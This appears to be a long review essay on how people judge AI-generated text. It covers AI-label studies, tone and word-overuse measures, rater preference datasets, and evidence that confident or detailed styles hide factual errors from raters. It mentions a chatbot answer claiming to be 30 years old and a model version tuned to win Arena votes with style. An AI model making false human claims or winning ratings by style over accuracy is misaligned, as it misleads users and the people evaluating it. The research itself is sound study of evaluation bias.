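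The experiment measured what people said they would do, which is weaker evidence than an actual payment. Kim and Sundar also did not randomly assign belief in machines, so people who held it may have differed in other ways, such as how often they shopped online. But the result shows why an average can mislead, since a label may have a clear effect on believers that looks smaller when researchers combine them with everyone else.

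*How humans process language (they think) is machine generated* found that participants believed sentences labelled as AI-generated even when they considered the source unreliable. They also accepted presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. For example, "Anna's brother is late" takes for granted that Anna has a brother. Participants behaved similarly in a second experiment, where the source was an unreliable human. The researchers suggest that people may reason about machine language as they do about human language. If so, a rater could give a chatbot a low score for reliability and still believe what it wrote.

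Labeling a personal message as machine-written does harm. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, had 647 people imagine receiving an email in one of four situations, ranging from personal to professional. They told one group that the sender had written the message, another that an AI had generated it, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about AI. The text was the same for every group.

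People thought much less of the sender when they knew that an AI had written the message. When nobody mentioned AI, they thought as well of the sender as people who knew that the message was human. Zhu and Molnar interpret this with a formula for impressions under uncertainty:

$$I_U = p_H I_H + p_{AI} I_{AI}$$

Here $I_H$ and $I_{AI}$ are the impressions made by a human-written and an AI-written message, and $p_H$ and $p_{AI}$ are the probabilities the reader gives to each. Suppose a human message scores 80 and an AI one scores 40. A reader who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of AI should then give an unlabelled message 70. Participants without any information behaved as if they would give it about 80, which implies that they put the chance of AI near zero or hadn't thought about it. Yet 46% of the sample had used AI to write messages within the previous two weeks.

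Across this experiment and a second one, Zhu and Molnar tested more than 1,300 people. Writing in The Conversation, a site where academics present their research, Molnar reported that participants called senders "lazy" and "insincere" when a message was labelled as AI-written, and "genuine" and "thoughtful" when the same message was labelled as human-written. People who often used AI penalised senders slightly less when they knew AI had been used, but they were no more suspicious than other people when they didn't know.

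The label's effects differ because people want different things from different messages. An apology is evidence that the sender is sorry, partly because the sender took the trouble to write it. If an AI wrote it, that evidence is gone, however good the wording. Molnar told PsyPost, for *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, that such apologies sound "inauthentic and hollow". A customer buying a plane ticket wants a competent, discreet agent to handle the card number, and doesn't care whether the agent means what it says. Many people credit machines with competence and discretion.

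The experiments also differ in what people judged. In the booking experiment, they decided whether to trust the machine. In the message experiments, they judged a person who had used a machine, and they could blame that person for not making an effort. A chatbot that answers a question under its own name isn't standing in for a person whom raters could blame in this way, so the penalty for AI apologies is probably weak evidence of how they treat an ordinary chatbot answer.

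But the machine label does not always help in factual tasks. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that the participant held. It was introduced to some people as an AI and to others as an expert, and the label had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment about COVID-19. People's confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 when they thought they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought it was a human. They also saw the supposed human as more neutral, the reverse of what the machine heuristic predicts.

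Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the topic is their own health, or that the public has grown warier of chatbots. They also question whether the machine heuristic applies to chatbots at all, since researchers first studied it in simpler systems such as news recommenders. Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, those who held the heuristic more strongly did change their minds more. But Ballot and colleagues measured the heuristic after the conversation, so a persuasive chatbot may have improved people's opinion of machines.

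A label also matters less when it applies to everything a person is judging. In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues told one group that an AI had written all ten Airbnb profiles and another that the hosts had. Average trust in the hosts was 66.64 out of 100 in both groups. The penalty for AI appeared only when participants believed that an AI had written some profiles and hosts had written others. Raters who compare two chatbot answers know that neither comes from a person, so they are closer to the group who thought an AI had written every profile.

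### Messages that suit a machine

Kim and Duhachek (2020) tested the stereotype more directly in *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion* by varying both the source and the message. They drew on construal-level theory, which holds that people can think about an action concretely, in terms of how to do it, or abstractly, in terms of why. They argued that people see AI as having no goals or intentions of its own, and therefore associate it with how to do things. Advice about "how" should then suit an AI better than advice about "why".

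Boston University's *Artificial intelligence and persuasion* (2020) summarizes research by Kim and Duhachek, including an experiment in which participants visited a website that encouraged them to use sunscreen. The advice came from either a human doctor or IBM's AI system Watson. It was either concrete, explaining how to use sunscreen (for instance, by applying it 30 minutes before going out), or abstract, explaining why (to have healthy skin). Participants then rated how likely they were to use sunscreen. Watson's concrete message was significantly more persuasive than its abstract one, while the type of message made no significant difference when the advice came from the doctor. Across all their experiments, which included 1,668 people, Kim and Duhachek found that messages from AI worked better when they were concrete.

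To see what this design adds, let $H$ be how persuasive the "how" message is and $W$ how persuasive the "why" message is, each with a subscript for the source. The effect of the match between message and machine is then a difference between two differences:

$$\text{match} = (H_{AI} - W_{AI}) - (H_{human} - W_{human})$$

Suppose, with invented scores, that Watson gets 5.2 for "how" and 4.4 for "why", while the doctor gets 4.8 for both. Watson's gap is 0.8 and the doctor's is 0, so subtracting the second from the first gives a match effect of 0.8. If people simply liked practical advice, the doctor's "how" message would score higher too, and subtracting the doctor's gap would remove that effect. Any general advantage or disadvantage of being an AI would affect both of Watson's messages equally, so it would drop out of Watson's gap.

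A label study uses only one of the messages. With these numbers, a researcher who tested the "how" message would conclude that an AI label makes advice more persuasive (5.2 against 4.8), while one who tested the "why" message would conclude that it makes advice less persuasive (4.4 against 4.8). This could explain some of the disagreement between label studies, if their texts suited a machine to different degrees.

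Kim and Duhachek also changed what people expected of the AI. The advantage of concrete messages depended on whether the AI could learn independently from its environment, which most people don't expect of a machine. This ties the effect to people's beliefs about AI, and not just to some other difference between Watson and a doctor. The University of Technology Sydney, where Kim worked, reports that human-like features or a human name also made an AI's messages about "why" more persuasive.

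The same pattern appeared more recently with chatbots that raise money for charity. *When AI Chatbots Ask for Donations* (2025) reports four experiments in which people found an abstract appeal about a charity's values less credible from a chatbot than from a human agent. This reduced their trust in the charity and their willingness to donate. The effect was smaller when the chatbot looked human-like. When a human agent made the appeal, responses to abstract and concrete versions did not differ significantly.

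These results look more like a penalty for violating expectations than a reward for meeting them. People rated the chatbot lower for talking about values, which would be a negative violation in language expectancy theory. In preference data, the penalty and the reward would look the same.

Kim and Duhachek's work is about as close as this research gets to a stereotype-match effect, but it concerns what an AI talks about, not how it sounds. Their "how" and "why" messages contain different information. Both answers to the battery question cover the same subject, and the suspicion is that a list in an impersonal tone gains trust through its form. An AI could explain why sunscreen matters in a numbered list, or how to apply it in a chatty paragraph, and the experiments don't show which version people would trust more.

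These studies also don't show whether a good match can make people accept something false. The advice in the sunscreen experiment was reasonable in both versions, so participants had no error to overlook. Each participant also saw one message and reported an intention, whereas a rater sees two answers and chooses one. Comparing answers might make people pay more attention to accuracy, or it might make differences in style more noticeable.

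The last of the 2019 experiments by Jakesch and colleagues came closer to testing style and found a negative effect. It used profiles that had looked AI-like or human-like to earlier readers, and 208 people rated their trust in the hosts on a 100-point scale. Those who thought the hosts had written everything trusted the AI-like profiles 1.8 points more, but this difference was not significant. Another group was told that an AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones, so they had to judge from the text. They trusted the AI-like profiles 1.3 points less than the human-like ones. The shift of about 3 points between the groups was significant only in an analysis that allowed for some people being more trusting than others. It suggests that sounding like a machine can reduce trust when readers want to hear from a person, but a chatbot's users already know they are hearing from a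 machine.

The conspiracy experiment by Boissin and colleagues tested tone in a conversation about facts. They labelled the chatbot as either an AI or an expert and instructed it to use either a neutral or a very human-like tone. If people trusted an AI more for sounding like one, the neutral tone should have worked better under the AI label than under the expert label. Among 955 participants, the researchers found no significant effect of tone and no sign that its effect depended on the label. A statistical comparison strongly favoured a model that left out both.

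This is the best evidence here against a stereotype-match effect on persuasion, but it has limitations. In the group that expected an expert, only 45% clearly described their partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI. A neutral tone is also a mild version of machine-like style, without the lists and stock phrases that people complain about. And the chatbot always argued for the better-supported view, with evidence that participants could read. Tone may matter more to a rater who can't judge the evidence and has to choose between two answers, one of which is wrong.

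## Whether machine-like answers win preference comparisons

Preference data record which answers won, so researchers can check whether the winners sound more like machines than the losers. Even if they do, the cause might be a general style bias, because the datasets don't measure what raters expected. Finding no such pattern would be stronger evidence against a stereotype-match effect, although a stronger dislike of machine-like style could hide a real effect. The results so far depend a lot on which part of the style researchers measure: an impersonal tone, lists, favoured words, or whatever makes readers guess that an AI wrote a text.

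### A score for human-like tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured tone with a score called HumT. It rests on the observation that some sentences are more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said". For a text $s$,

$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

The probabilities come from GPT-2, an early language model. Suppose GPT-2 gives "He said Hello!" and "She said Hello!" a combined probability 1.5 times that of "It said Hello!". The score for "Hello!" is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. If the ratio for a piece of code is 0.8, its score is about −0.22. These numbers are invented, but Cheng and colleagues do report positive scores for greetings and negative scores for code.

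To check the HumT score, the researchers had four students sort texts by whether each seemed to come from a human-like entity. The students mostly agreed, and the texts they called human-like had higher scores on average. High-scoring texts used "I" and other pronouns more and had warmer words, while low-scoring texts were more analytical and used longer words. HumT therefore measures the impersonal part of machine-like style fairly well, but it doesn't directly measure the use of lists or words like "delve".

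Cheng and colleagues then compared preferred and rejected answers in five datasets with more than 400,000 examples. In all five, the preferred answers had a lower average HumT score. The gap was largest in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Preferred answers there averaged about 0.04 and rejected ones about 0.08. Since HumT is a logarithm, this makes the preferred answers about 4% less human-like ($e^{0.04-0.08} \approx 0.96$). Race, gender, age and familiarity with language models made no significant difference.

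When a PRISM user just said hello, by contrast, the preferred answers were about 3% more human-like than the rejected ones, though this difference was not significant. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, the preferred answers were less human-like in all ten topics that Cheng and colleagues identified, including life advice. The difference was significant for every topic except mathematics.

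Two of the five datasets provide little evidence of how people judge chatbots. An AI supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset consists of Reddit posts, which people wrote for other people. The other three are PRISM, the Arena data and HH.

A bigger problem is that the less human-like answer was often better. In one Arena example, a user asked a chatbot how old it was. The rejected answer was "i am 30 years old", and the preferred one explained that it was an AI without a physical form. In another, a user asked how to make some code run asynchronously. The rejected answer was "No problem, I can help you with that!", and the preferred one listed ways to do it. A rater who cared only about truth and usefulness would have made the same choices. Such examples are also less common now than when these datasets were collected, since current chatbots rarely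 claim to have an age.

The score has technical limits too. GPT-2 scores only the first 300 characters of an answer, where chatbots put their pleasantries, so an answer that opens with "Great question!" and continues with a page of impersonal bullet points may count as human-like. In some of the texts, low scores also correlated with higher word counts. Raters often prefer longer answers, so length could account for part of the gap. Cheng and colleagues compared averages without adjusting for it.

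### A model trained to sound less human

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by deliberately changing the tone. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta, to sound less human, using a method they call DumT. It uses direct preference optimization, which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. They picked 500 pairs in which the preferred answer also had the lower HumT score, so the model learned to imitate the less human-like answers.

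They then recruited 492 people in the United States to compare the new model's answers with the original's. They used 500 prompts on which the new model had sounded noticeably less human, and took a majority vote among three people for each prompt. The new model won 40% of the comparisons and the original won 36%, which is not a significant difference. On prompts from PRISM, the new model won 44% and the original won 35%.

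Even a clear win would have been hard to interpret. The model learned to imitate answers that raters had preferred, and they had preferred them for many reasons besides tone. Cheng and colleagues also trained a control model on 500 randomly chosen pairs, and it too became less human-like. This supports their finding that ordinary preference data favour an impersonal tone. But the participants never compared DumT with this control model, so nobody knows whether deliberately changing the tone added anything to the effect of ordinary preference training.

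Participants' comments are more informative than the vote. Many of those who chose the less human-like answer said that it was "less wordy" or "more to the point". That answer skipped the compliments and follow-up questions and used the space for information. They would presumably have liked the same answer from a human expert, so their choice reflects either a general style bias or a sensible preference for more content.

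Other comments were about whether an AI can feel or care. One prompt came from someone who had to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family. Both models suggested an approach, but the original began by saying how sorry it was. One participant disliked the AI "implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things", and another objected to AI models that "pretend to care". Almost nobody would object to a grief counsellor who opened with the same words, so this complaint depends on who is speaking. In language expectancy theory, the expression of sympathy is a negative violation because the wording is improper for a machine. These comments are evidence that expectations affect some choices, but the effect is a penalty for insincerity, and nobody wrote that an answer seemed more accurate because it sounded like a machine.

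Some participants instead preferred the original model's answers, calling them "friendly", "personable" or "engaging", and one said that the winning answer "just feels less robotic". Cheng and colleagues also tried a simpler method, instructing a model to sound less human. People disliked the results, which often seemed "mechanical" or "robotic" and had awkward wording. If raters rewarded answers for matching a stereotype of machines, robotic answers should have done well. These raters seem to have wanted answers that were pleasant to read but free of false feeling.

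### Rules against acting like a person

The participants in that study were asked only which answer they preferred, so their objections to feigned feeling were their own. Professional raters may be required to mark it as a fault. In an early example, DeepMind had raters judge whether Sparrow, a research chatbot it presented in 2022, broke rules against claiming feelings or pretending to have a human identity. The "scope" criterion in Hosking and colleagues' error checks and the OpenAI guides that Cox saw have a similar purpose.

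There are good reasons for such rules. A chatbot that claims to be 30 years old is telling the user something false, and one that expresses affection may mislead a lonely person. But a rater may reject a chatty answer only because of these rules, and a reward model will still learn to score dry answers higher.

Researchers could usefully separate answers that make false claims about being human from answers that are merely informal. Rules like Sparrow's forbid a chatbot to say it has a body, but they don't forbid contractions or jokes. If raters working under such rules also mark down harmless informality, they are either applying the rules too broadly or following a preference of their own.

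### Answers that look artificial and still win

HumT is a computer's estimate of tone. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked people directly. They paired AI answers with real answers to the same questions from the discussion sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and hid the votes and the writers' names. One hundred students at a university judged all 400 pairs. For each pair, they chose which answer looked more like the work of a real user of the site and which one they would prefer to like or endorse.

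The AI answers came in three versions. A model wrote the direct version without an example to follow. For the second version, the model was given a real answer to imitate. The third version started as a direct answer. A program removed passages that explained too much, such as numbered steps, spelled-out causes and phrases announcing the next point, and a model then filled the gaps while trying to keep the facts and the opinion the same. The table gives the share of pairs in which most of the students chose the AI answer.

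| AI answer | Looked more human than the real answer | Preferred to the real answer | 95% confidence interval for preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.7% | 60.4% | 52.0–68.3% |
| Imitating a real answer | 25.4% | 63.4% | 55.0–71.1% |
| Edited to explain less | 31.1% | 67.4% | 59.0–74.8% |

In 93.3% of the direct comparisons, the students thought the real answer looked more human, but they still preferred the AI's answer 60.4% of the time. An answer can therefore win even when it sounds artificial. The students may have liked the artificial sound, or they may have liked something else about the answers despite it.

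The results for the edited answers support the second explanation. These answers sounded less artificial, but the win rate rose from 60.4% to 67.4%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the increase may be due to chance, but the rate should have fallen if evaluators simply preferred answers that matched their stereotype of an AI.

The students preferred the AI answer more often when it looked more human than the real one. This can be worked out from how often the majority's two choices disagreed, which Zhang and colleagues also report. Across all three versions, the AI answer looked more human in 84 pairs, and the students preferred it in 72 of them (86%). It looked less human in the other 316 pairs, and they preferred it in 183 (58%).

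However, the students answered both questions on the same page, so their response to one may have influenced their response to the other. A student who liked an answer might have assumed a person wrote it. Nobody checked whether the preferred answers were correct. The study is good evidence that people can prefer text they recognise as AI-written, but weaker evidence about what they prefer when they know both answers come from a machine.

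Readers don't always prefer AI text to human text, even when they don't know which is which. *AI AI Bias* (2024), by Laurito, Davis and colleagues, mainly studied whether language models favour text by other language models, but research assistants also made some of the same choices. The assistants read pairs of descriptions of the same product or scientific paper, one written by a person and one by a model, and could say they had no preference.

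| Text | Model | Chose the model's text | Chose the human's text | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product description | GPT-3.5 | 94 | 185 | 42 |
| Product description | GPT-4 | 59 | 138 | 17 |
| Paper abstract | GPT-3.5 | 114 | 100 | 35 |
| Paper abstract | GPT-4 | 167 | 88 | 24 |

The human assistants chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 28% of the time, while GPT-4 chose them 88% of the time when comparing the same kinds of text. For paper abstracts, the assistants chose GPT-4's version 60% of the time. Laurito and colleagues call this small baseline preliminary. The product results may also reflect shoppers' habit of discounting hype. One of the prompts for writing the descriptions asked the model to make the product attractive to buyers, and the researchers noticed that it produced overstated text.

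Still, the difference between the two kinds of text fits the earlier finding that what people accept depends on context. Scientific abstracts are supposed to be impersonal and orderly, so a model's writing habits do little harm there and may help. An advertisement has to make someone want something. If the assistants generally liked machine-like text, that should have helped GPT-4 in both cases.

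### Words that language models overuse

The words that people associate with AI are easier to isolate than tone. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward tested whether raters prefer text that contains them. Even a slight preference among raters could lead chatbots to use these words as often as they do.

Juzek and Ward first needed a list of words that training with human feedback might have encouraged. They compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 model. Base had only learned to predict text, while Instruct had also learned to follow instructions and been trained on preference data. The researchers gave each version the first half of each of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in common use, and asked it to continue. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in Base's text to 51.4 in Instruct's, and the verb "underscore" rose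 from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it also used almost all of them more often than the people who wrote the original second halves.

Each word got a score equal to its percentage increase divided by 1,000. "Underscore", which increased by 2,829%, scored about 2.8, while "of", which increased by 2%, scored about 0.002. A text's score was the sum of its words' scores.

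To make the test pairs, Juzek and Ward reduced 50 other abstracts to keywords and had Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set. They discarded any shorter than 90 words or longer than 110, and any that contained one of 21 notorious AI words, such as "delve" and "realm". For each set of keywords, they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one, and kept 30 pairs with large differences in score and similar lengths. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones 1.7 points and 104 words.

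They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and asked each to judge 20 of the pairs. They excluded 46.8% of these people, most of them for failing checks that told them to click a particular button. This left 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings. Raters chose the abstract with more of the overused words in 52.4% of them.

The result is significant by the usual test, with a probability below 1% that chance alone would produce it. But that test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although the same people rated many pairs and each pair got about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same estimate, 52.4%, which they report as highly significant, but their statistic ($z = 33.2$) compares 52.4% with zero rather than with 50%, the relevant baseline. That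 statistic implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is 1.5 standard errors above 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 49% to 55%. The preference may well be real, but this experiment provides weaker evidence for it than the reported significance suggests.

The effect, if real, is small. A win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score difference of about 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the battery list.

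High-scoring abstracts that contained the word "nuanced" won only 46.6% of the time, while those without it won 54.5%. "Nuanced" has a score of 8.3, which is higher than the average total for a high-scoring abstract. Pairs that contained it therefore had some of the largest score differences in the experiment, so a preference for overused words should have been clearest in those pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to readers.

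In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) describe an experiment in which 201 people in India compared abstracts with and without 21 words typical of ChatGPT. Participants showed no significant preference overall. They chose the abstract without these words about 58% of the time when the other abstract used "delve" in its first sentence. Otherwise, they chose the abstract with the typical words very slightly more often, though the difference wasn't significant. The experiment was small, with 607 relevant ratings. ChatGPT also had to work particular words into each text, which can spoil the writing when a word such as "surpasses" doesn't fit the content.

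The two experiments suggest that overused words may help a text slightly when readers don't notice them, but hurt it when readers recognise them as typical of AI. A stereotype-match effect would have the opposite result, with readers favouring text that uses "delve", the word that most clearly sounds like a machine.

But neither experiment was a good test of that effect. The instructions in the 2025 study described the texts as "research summaries", so raters were probably comparing them with their idea of how scientists write. Scientists do use words like "underscore", and a reader who doesn't understand a medical abstract could take them as a sign of competence. Juzek and Ward similarly propose that raters who skim unfamiliar text may use certain words as a proxy for quality, which would be a general style bias. They also consider the age and dialect of raters as explanations, but their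 data can't separate these from the effect of skimming.

### How preferences differ between datasets

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identified features from the data, rather than starting with one as Cheng and colleagues had. For each pair of answers, they converted both into lists of numbers representing meaning and style, and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such differences down into a few recurring features. A language model described each feature in words. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when the two answers were equally long.

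Some of their results bear directly on machine-like style:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Meta's dataset | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Definite opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
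| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

Raters consistently favoured only two features across the datasets, structured formatting and answering the question directly. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators in Meta's dataset prefer paragraphs to lists, and annotators in that dataset disagreed about this more than about any other feature.

Preferences about tone vary far more. Informality helps an answer on Reddit and in Arena but hurts it in PRISM and HH. In PRISM, dislike of an informal, expressive tone was the strongest of the 12 preferences that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets. Flippant jokes also help in Arena and hurt in HH.

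The subject probably affects which tone people prefer more than the speaker does. The contrast between Reddit and PRISM gives some support to the stereotype-match idea, that people want each speaker to sound as expected. Reddit users read posts by people and like slang and anecdotes, while PRISM participants knew that they were talking to chatbots and preferred a neutral, formal tone. But Arena's voters also know that they are judging chatbots, and they like informality. PRISM's organisers encouraged participants to discuss contentious topics such as abortion and religion, where many people would want a calm, balanced answer from anyone. Arena's visitors ask about whatever they like, and some of them are there for fun.

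The Arena results can be reconciled with Cheng and colleagues' finding that preferred answers in Arena data were less human-like, because the two studies measured different things. HumT falls when an answer drops "I" and the opening pleasantries. The informal tone that Movva and colleagues measured includes jokes, exclamation marks and emojis, and an answer can be full of emojis without saying "I'm happy to help". By 2026, a cheerful answer with emojis may strike people as typical of a chatbot. A single scale from "human" to "machine" can't represent such an answer well.

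Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions by a different method in *Feedback Forensics*. They had an AI model mark which of two answers showed more of a given trait, such as confidence, and compared its marks with the raters' choices. Their measure, strength, runs from −1 to 1. It is the agreement between marks and choices, corrected for chance, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the trait differed. If a trait differs in half of the pairs and the corrected agreement in those pairs is 0.4, its strength is 0.2.

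In 10,000 Arena conversations, structured formatting had the highest strength (0.17), followed by verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), and the use of examples and confident statements (both 0.10). This doesn't prove that voters cared more about formatting than correctness. The AI model that marked the traits may have been better at spotting lists than errors, and a trait marked less accurately will appear weaker than it is. In PRISM, raters favoured polite and less casual language, in line with Movva and colleagues' results.

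In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena and released a different version to the public. Findeis and colleagues used the same method to compare the two and found that the Arena version was much more verbose and enthusiastic, used more personal pronouns and bold text, and was less formal. They don't establish why the versions differed, but the Arena version would have been an odd choice if voters there rewarded chatbots for being impersonal.

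Both analyses are correlational, so an answer formatted as a list may have won because of the advice it contained. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness might be the main influence on those choices and their method was unlikely to detect it. Their results therefore describe preferences on questions that often have no right answer, and cannot show whether evaluators prefer a well-formatted wrong answer to a plainly formatted correct one.

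In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 conversations, both experts and non-experts judged each pair of answers. Findeis and colleagues found that the two groups favoured the same traits, including verbosity, structured formatting and formal language, but that experts favoured them less strongly. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 for experts and 0.37 for non-experts. For structured formatting it was 0.22 to 0.23 against 0.25 to 0.26, and for formal language 0.10 to 0.11 against 0.12 to 0.13. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb. This is plausible, because people who know a subject can judge more than the look of an answer, but the gaps for formatting and formality are small.

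## Whether style hides errors from raters

A liking for confident or tidy answers does the most harm if it stops raters from noticing mistakes, because they can't weigh a mistake they missed against the answer's virtues. To tell whether raters missed a mistake or saw it and liked the answer anyway, researchers have to establish which answers are correct without relying on the raters, and few studies of preferences do this. To blame a stereotype about machines, they would also have to show that raters miss fewer errors when the same words come from a person.

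### What a factual error costs an answer

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to "how to" questions, most of them written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic or getting a fact wrong. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Separating the groups mattered because when the error-checkers also gave overall scores, their scores followed the errors more closely.

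A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most. Factual errors and misreported information from the prompt each lowered it much less.

The people giving scores may have noticed the factual errors and forgiven them, or they may have missed them. The regression can't show which, because it relates their scores to errors that a different group marked. If that group marked factual errors unreliably, the regression would also underestimate how much real errors affect scores.

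Hosking and colleagues also planted answers that belonged to a different prompt. A recipe for sloe gin is irrelevant to a request for a news summary, but the recipe can still be correct. The researchers told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request, but the crowdworkers still marked more factual errors and more self-contradictions in the misplaced answers than in correctly placed answers from the same model. This is a halo effect, in which a general impression of something affects judgements of its separate qualities. The crowdworkers apparently decided that an answer was bad and then expected it to be wrong. A pleasing style could have the opposite effect, making an answer seem good and therefore correct.

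### Confident wording and missed errors

In a second experiment, the researchers added the hidden instructions that made answers sound authoritative or hesitant. They also added two more, one for simple words, as if for a child, and one for long words and technical terms. This produced 1,500 answers. As before, separate groups of crowdworkers marked errors and gave overall scores, while a third group rated how assertive and how complex each answer was.

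The researchers checked 300 of these answers themselves, as a benchmark. The table shows the share of answers in which each set of judges found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

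Crowdworkers reported too few errors in every style, even though their instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The gap was widest for authoritative answers, where they reported errors at about a tenth of the researchers' rate, compared with more than half for hesitant answers. Crowdworkers reported errors in hesitant answers three times as often as in authoritative ones, while the researchers found errors in hesitant answers half as often.

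The benchmark is small: its percentages imply that the researchers checked between 48 and 60 answers in each style, so the 24.6% is about 14 answers and the 12.5% about 6. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Hesitant answers were also shorter, so they had less room for errors. It is therefore uncertain whether authoritative answers were less accurate, but the benchmark gives no reason to believe, as the crowdworkers did, that they were more accurate.

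Comparing error rates also doesn't show whether the two sets of judges marked errors in the same answers. Crowdworkers may have been better at finding real errors in hesitant answers, or a hesitant tone may have made them suspect errors that weren't there. Either way, tone affected a judgement that was supposed to be about facts.

Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity). This alone doesn't show that assertiveness raises scores, since raters may see an answer as assertive because it is good. The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause and effect, and they suggest that raters penalised doubt more than they rewarded confidence. Asking for assertiveness raised scores only slightly, while asking for hesitancy produced the lowest scores of all.

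The crowdworkers believed that a chatbot had written every answer, including those written by people, so the experiment can't show whether an authoritative style would hide errors just as well in answers they attributed to a person. It probably would, because the hypothesis came from research on how people judge human speakers, whose accents and manner of speaking affect how trustworthy and intelligent they seem. The result shows a general style bias but provides no evidence that raters favor answers that match their stereotype of an AI.

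### Long and detailed explanations

Like confidence, detail may hide errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another, and gave them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. That figure is out of date, because current models are far better at programming, but the study also tested whether programmers noticed the errors.

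Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, had 20 minutes to compare ChatGPT's answers with the accepted human answers to up to eight questions. The answers were unlabelled and identically formatted, and the programmers could search the web and run the code. They failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

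The 77% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so someone who ignored correctness would have ended up with wrong answers about 63% of the time. With 12 participants and 56 pairs of ratings, the difference between 63% and 77% means little. On average, the programmers also rated the human answers as more correct, giving them 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's.

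Seven of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made them believe wrong answers. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors.

The study compared ChatGPT's answers with people's, but it never presented the same answer under both labels. The programmers identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, often from its formal language or structure, so they had some idea of machine style. The study didn't test whether recognizing that style made them trust the answers more. Two participants said they trusted wrong answers because ChatGPT was good at imitating human ones, which points the other way.

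*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) isolated the effect of length. Its 301 participants read exam or trivia questions with a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

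A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, used explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence, in about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging it. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest, and the statistical comparison moderately favoured no difference.

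This is stronger evidence than the Stack Overflow comparison, because the same answers appeared with explanations of different lengths. Again, though, none of the explanations were written by a person. Steyvers and colleagues mention a similar effect in peer review, where readers find longer reviews more persuasive and informative even when they contain no more information. People wrote those reviews, so a preference for length probably has little to do with machines.

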